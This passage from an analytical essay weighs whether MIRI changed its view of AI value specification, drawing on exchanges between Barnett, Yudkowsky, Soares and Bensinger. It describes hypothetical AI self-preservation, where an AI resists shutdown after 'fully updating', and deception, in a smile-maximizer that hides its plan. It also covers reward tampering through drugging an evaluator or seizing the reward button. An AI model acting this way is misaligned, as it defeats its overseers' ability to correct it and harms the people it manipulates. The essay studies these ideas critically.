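3. OpenAI's language model GPT-4, then a few months old, gave reasonable answers to ethical questions and generally did what people meant rather than what they literally said. A successor could soon serve as the function.
4. Producing the function is therefore easier than MIRI had suggested, and it is false that MIRI only ever thought the caring part was hard.

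Barnett did not say that MIRI had expected AI systems to misunderstand human values. He put this disclaimer at the top of the essay and asked readers to remember it if they remembered nothing else. He also did not say that GPT-4 cares about human values, or that anyone had completely solved value identification.

Barnett expected MIRI to object that an ordinary person's moral judgement is too low a standard. He answered by citing "The Hidden Complexity of Wishes", a 2007 essay in which Yudkowsky imagined a device that grants wishes literally. Someone whose mother is in a burning building wishes for her to be further from its centre, and the device may get her out dead or badly burned. Yudkowsky wrote that a description of all the judgements the wisher would make could be finite but not short. Barnett took this to mean that the missing information is already in the wisher's brain, and that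 the standard in 2007 was therefore an ordinary person's judgement.

He also guessed at why MIRI had been pessimistic. If AI systems learned to understand language only shortly before they became dangerous, programmers would have no time to use that understanding. There is some evidence for this from 2010, when Yudkowsky quoted a remark that controlling Earth's destiny is "only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English" and called it well said. Bensinger later acknowledged that he and Yudkowsky had not expected such good language models so early, and that this had changed some of their models of AI. So at least one reason for thinking that AI would understand language too late to help no longer holds. That fits a change in emphasis better than a rewording, although neither man said how much of the problem he had thought this was.

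### The replies from MIRI

Yudkowsky replied in the comments that he had never, since 1996, thought it would be hard to get a superintelligence to predict what people approve of. He said that MIRI had always been talking about getting something into an AI's preferences, which is different from getting it into its predictions. He compared better predictions to smoother ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine, which would need bearings but is impossible for other reasons. He conceded that he had not foreseen GPT-4 and so had not worded his older explanations to prevent this misreading.

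Barnett answered that he had never attributed the mistaken view to MIRI. Yudkowsky's statement about 1996 may well be accurate, but it does not help us choose among the three explanations, because all of them are consistent with MIRI having expected a superintelligence to understand people.

Soares replied that the hard part of specifying values is singling out a concept that remains good when a very powerful AI optimizes for it, not working out that you should call an ambulance when a friend is in labour and your car has a flat tyre. What people say they value, what they applaud and what is worth optimizing for may coincide in everyday questions but differ under that much optimization. As a rough test, he proposed training a model only on text up to 1990, asking it what superintelligent machines should do, and seeing whether it comes up with anything like coherent extrapolated volition,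 Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal. He did not expect the next generation of models to manage this.

He also recalled estimating that being able to aim an AI at something of your choosing, such as diamond, was at least 80 per cent of the problem. He thought he was probably on record about this but did not say where. Without a date or a document, the estimate is weak evidence that only the wording changed. He conceded that the success of language models removes one possible reason for thinking human values would be hard to convey, which is that an AI might develop with almost no exposure to people. But he didn't remember anyone relying on that reason.

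Bensinger went through Barnett's quotations one by one because he thought this would be more convincing than repeating what MIRI used to believe. He pointed out that Soares's "no easy task" comes from a paragraph about ontology identification, the problem of finding the right part of an AI's model of the world. Programmers would have to find the AI's representation of a person's preferences and connect it to the AI's own motives, in a way that survived when the AI came to model the person as cells and atoms. Bensinger is right about the paragraph, so the quotation is poor evidence that MIRI was worried about answering moral questions.

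Barnett also cited a fable from Yudkowsky's 2016 Stanford talk, in which an AI that maximizes smiles finds a way around a penalty for drugging people, like the happiness maximizer in Soares's paper. It talks to its programmers in English and hides its new plan once it realises that they would object. As Bensinger noted, this AI understands people very well. But the programmers easily get it to pursue what they write down, including the penalty, and fail because they keep writing down the wrong thing. Someone who already thought that getting an AI to pursue a goal was most of the problem could have told this story to make a narrower point, but it is a more natural choice for someone who thought much of the difficulty lay in specifying the goal.

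Barnett explained the difference between an AI that understands values and a function people can use. Bensinger said he saw the difference but still didn't think MIRI had "ever considered this an important part of the alignment problem". Barnett responded with a passage from Arbital that he assumed Yudkowsky had written.

### "The whole problem"

The passage comes from *Problem of fully updated deference*, which examines a proposal to make an AI accept correction by leaving it uncertain about its own goal. The AI would then let people switch it off because they know something about the goal that it doesn't.

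Suppose an AI thinks people want either roads, canals or parks, and gives each a probability of one third. If it picks one and pursues it, the result is worth 10 if it guessed right and nothing otherwise, or about 3.3 on average. If it lets people switch it off, they will pursue the right goal themselves, less skilfully, and achieve 6. The AI therefore prefers being switched off to guessing. But it can also watch people until it knows what they want and then pursue that goal itself. Even if watching reduces the result by 1, this is worth 9, so the AI resists being switched off. Once it has learned all it can from people, it has "fully updated" and has no further reason to defer to them.

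This would do no harm if the AI always learned the right goal. But if its rule for inferring the goal from evidence is wrong, it will reach a wrong conclusion and defend it. Ideally, the programmers would have a function that takes a complete physical description of the universe and returns what we truly value. A superintelligence would be good at working out the description, so having the function "probably solves the whole problem". As of 2017, no formal proposal for such a function had survived criticism.

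The phrase "the whole problem" is ambiguous. The sentence before it is about the central problem of value identification, so it may mean only the whole of that. Further down, however, the page describes a "total solution" in which programmers know how to write a rule that reliably leads to the right values. They would then have reduced the alignment of superintelligence to building an AI that uses the rule, and could tell the AI to improve itself as fast as it liked.

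So building an AI that uses the rule is a separate task, which counts strongly against the idea that MIRI only later discovered the problem of getting an AI to pursue a goal. But nothing in the passage suggests that this task is most of the work, which is Soares's current view. The passage also continues Yudkowsky's 2004 view that the hardest task was finding a safe form for expressing a goal. It is good evidence that MIRI's emphasis shifted, with two reservations.

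One is that the function has to work on a description in terms of physics and under the full pressure of a superintelligence, whereas GPT-4 answers questions in ordinary language. Barnett replied that humanity doesn't need such a perfect function to survive, and quoted a later statement in which Yudkowsky said he was not asking for perfection, only for an AI that doesn't kill everyone. This exchange bears on how hard alignment is, but it does not settle which function Yudkowsky had in mind in 2017.

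The other reservation is about what Yudkowsky meant by "value identification." In 2015 he counted ontology identification among its difficulties, and that difficulty arises for a goal about diamond as much as for human values. Much of what he called value identification may therefore have been the problem of connecting any goal to the world, which MIRI's leaders now count as part of aiming. Someone who used the term this way could think value identification was an enormous problem and still think human values added little to it.

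Barnett later quoted a passage from Arbital's page on the complexity of value that is harder to explain in this way. According to the page, building a nice AI might not be especially hard if the right goals were scarcely more complex than maximizing diamond, but it is hard because "niceness requires a lot of work to specify". Soares holds almost the opposite view, that getting an AI to maximize diamond is most of the job. Apart from the cautious "might", the Arbital passage is just what we would expect if MIRI had once given much more weight to specification.

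### Why stress complexity if nobody can aim an AI?

MIRI spent a lot of effort showing that human values are complex, which is puzzling if the main problem was always that nobody could get an AI to pursue anything in particular. In May 2024, Yudkowsky added a note to "The Hidden Complexity of Wishes" to explain the connection. He wrote that the essay is about how much information has to get into an AI's preferences, not about what a superintelligence could predict.

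Barnett replied that a usable function would remove this difficulty, because developers would need only a short instruction to maximize whatever the function rates highly, and wouldn't have to put all of human morality into the AI's preferences. Yudkowsky answered that even a perfect function has to exist somewhere in the physical world. If it is a person pressing a button, the AI can discover that drugging the person or seizing the button produces the same signal, and come to value that instead. In the workshop, a creature that wants the inspector's approval has a reason to bribe the inspector. Barnett was more optimistic, because evaluating work is usually easier than producing it and developers can use other AI tools to help monitor the AI. By this point they were no longer arguing about the complexity of human values, but about what the AI would pursue.

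One commenter defended Yudkowsky with an analogy. A scientist wants to grow meat from cells that have about 500 particular genetic variants, but can only breed cells and test the results. A computer file listing the variants lets the scientist describe the target very briefly, as "the genome in this file", but doesn't help get the variants into a cell. Someone else objected that the comparison would be fair only if researchers had no idea how to use an AI's knowledge to direct its behavior, and that they now have several plausible plans for doing so.

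Another participant noticed that complexity adds little to the argument if the AI gets its goal by chance. If it takes N bits of information to specify a goal, the chance of hitting it at random is about one in 2^N. At 20 bits, this is already about one in a million, and even a crude goal that mentions human beings needs far more bits than that. Complexity matters much more when programmers have only partial control over the AI's goal, because they may then be able to give the AI a simple goal but not a complex one. MIRI's stress on complexity therefore makes most sense if its researchers expected programmers to have at least partial control, which is slight evidence for a shift in emphasis.

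Soares's other explanation was that he had usually begun with the fragility of values because most audiences need that step first. Later steps include having the AI work out what people want, and aiming for a limited task instead of an ideal future. This is plausible and fits MIRI's use of diamonds and strawberries as examples with more technical audiences. But it would also explain away almost any early text that focuses on human values, so it is weak evidence without a document from the time in which he ranked the problems.

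### What the older texts add

Yudkowsky wished his old conversations were all in one place so he could show how often he had distinguished prediction from preference. The transcript of one of them, a strategy discussion from October 2013 (MIRI, 2014), supports him. Dario Amodei asked whether a Google visual system based on statistical learning would be safe to put into a Friendly AI. Yudkowsky was basically happy with the idea, as long as the algorithm was well understood and the system supplied beliefs without making decisions. He was much more nervous about components that produce policies directly, especially policies for self-modification, where an error could "twist the future purpose of the system".

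He also said that he knew of no technique for taking a powerful cognitive engine "built of arbitrary stuff" and getting a Friendly AI out of it. He might reuse pieces of such a system, but he doubted that anyone could add a safe architecture to the whole. This is close to Soares's later warning that the first powerful minds will be a tangle with no place to put a goal. It is the best evidence from the period that Yudkowsky changed only his wording. But he was explaining why safety has to come first in the design, and he didn't compare the difficulty of designing an AI that way with the difficulty of writing down human values.

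Soares cited the 2016 abstract of his value-learning paper, where he wrote that even a machine that understood its designers' intentions "would not necessarily act as intended". In the abstract of an earlier version, he wrote that a superintelligent machine "will act as programmed", but that the formal specification might fit human intentions poorly. He already had the idea before 2016, since the paper released in January 2015 included the comparison with evolution and contraception, but he made it more prominent in the 2016 abstract. This is slight evidence that his emphasis changed, and rather better evidence that the change began long before language models made it convenient.

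Soares's talk at Google, published in 2017, suggests that his view was still changing. He came close to his later claim, but he named value learning alongside the objective's connection to the optimizer when he said where the critical work lay. That would be odd if he already thought aiming an AI was 80 per cent of the problem.

The new-view explanation best fits writers who pictured an AI's goal as a piece of code. Muehlhauser and Helm specified in a note that they meant a future design with a utility function that "encodes value for states of affairs", not the reinforcement learners of 2012. In "The genie knows, but doesn't care", an essay Bensinger posted before he worked at MIRI, the AI is dangerous because it follows its utility function exactly. Barnett pointed out that the genie cares a great deal about the objective its programmers gave it, but not about what they intended. Bensinger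 agreed with this reading, and he now finds it strange that the essay seems to assume programmers could give an AI a utility function they had written themselves. These writers largely took for granted that an AI would pursue the goal it was given. But this is little evidence about Yudkowsky, who was already worrying in 2013 about powerful systems that nobody could make friendly afterwards.

### Bensinger's memory of two terms

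Bensinger's most specific recollection is about "value specification", MIRI's label for one part of its agenda. He wrote in 2023 that MIRI had reluctantly settled on the term in 2014 for whatever part of alignment would remain once someone could get an AI to reliably maximize diamonds. He recalled that they had considered this remainder a "smallish but nontrivial part of the problem", and he suspected the label had needlessly confused people.

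If he is right, MIRI's researchers held a view very like Soares's nine years before Soares stated it. The structure of the 2014 agenda supports his account of what the term covered, because Soares and Fallenstein discussed the diamond maximizer under reliable agent designs and discussed human values separately. It doesn't support his estimate of how small a part value learning was. They called a solution to value learning "vital", which is compatible with that estimate, but they did not call it a small part of the work. His recollection is moderate evidence that the later emphasis was a clarification, and a 2014 note with the same estimate would make that evidence very strong.

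Bensinger also explained why MIRI stopped talking about "Friendly AI". He said the term had always covered the full technical problem of making powerful AI systems "safe and aimable", but that "friendliness" made the problem sound as though it was only about getting good values into the AI. MIRI therefore worked with the computer scientist Stuart Russell to introduce "alignment", a more neutral word. Russell, and later Paul Christiano, had in mind a different definition based on what an AI intends rather than on outcomes, so the field ended up with several definitions.

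Bensinger's account fits Yudkowsky's 2005 list, in which intending something good was only one of four problems, and makes it unlikely that MIRI thought only about choosing or writing down values. But people can use one term for two problems without indicating which they think is larger, so this history is weak evidence on whether MIRI later changed its emphasis or only its wording. "Aimable" is also a word from the later debate, and Bensinger may have read it back into the earlier one.

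### The dispute since 2024

When readers of the forum LessWrong reviewed Barnett's essay a year later, he stood by its content but regretted its careless wording. He restated his main claim as one about the whole community around 2015, not just MIRI. He said people commonly expected designers to give an AI a specific goal, which it would then follow rigidly even where the goal differed from what the designers meant. He considered this worry misguided for language models because they usually do what people mean.

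One reviewer agreed that the update was general, and wrote "we" instead of naming anyone at MIRI. According to this reviewer, people on the forum in 2007 thought it was impossible to extract even approximate human values safely and in a usable form. They thought a superintelligence could do it but would kill everyone first. The reviewer said GPT-3 had already changed many people's minds, and thought MIRI's replies showed how hard it is to notice one's own changes of mind in middle age. Another reviewer dismissed the later denials as inferior readings of the old essays, and argued that someone who had read the essays recently would remember them better than someone who read them in 2008.

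The reviewers' testimony suggests that the emphasis changed, but it is only weak evidence about MIRI. The reviewers are relying on memory, as readers rather than as authors, and a reader who had misunderstood Yudkowsky in 2007 would remember the same change. Still, it would be surprising for so many attentive readers to think specification was a central problem if the essays had clearly put most of the difficulty elsewhere.

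Barnett wrote in 2023 that MIRI's current arguments mattered far more than whether its old ones were mistaken. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) addressed the current arguments, objecting that Yudkowsky and Soares's book relies on vague theory, parables and analogies instead of evidence.

In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be*, Carlsmith accepts that an AI can know what honesty means without being motivated by it. But he thinks language models' early learning of human concepts makes those concepts more likely to shape what the models want. If so, Yudkowsky's ball-bearing analogy is misleading for trained networks, because training them to predict better would also make some progress on giving them the right preferences. An agent whose goal is a formula in its decision rule gets no such benefit from understanding people better.
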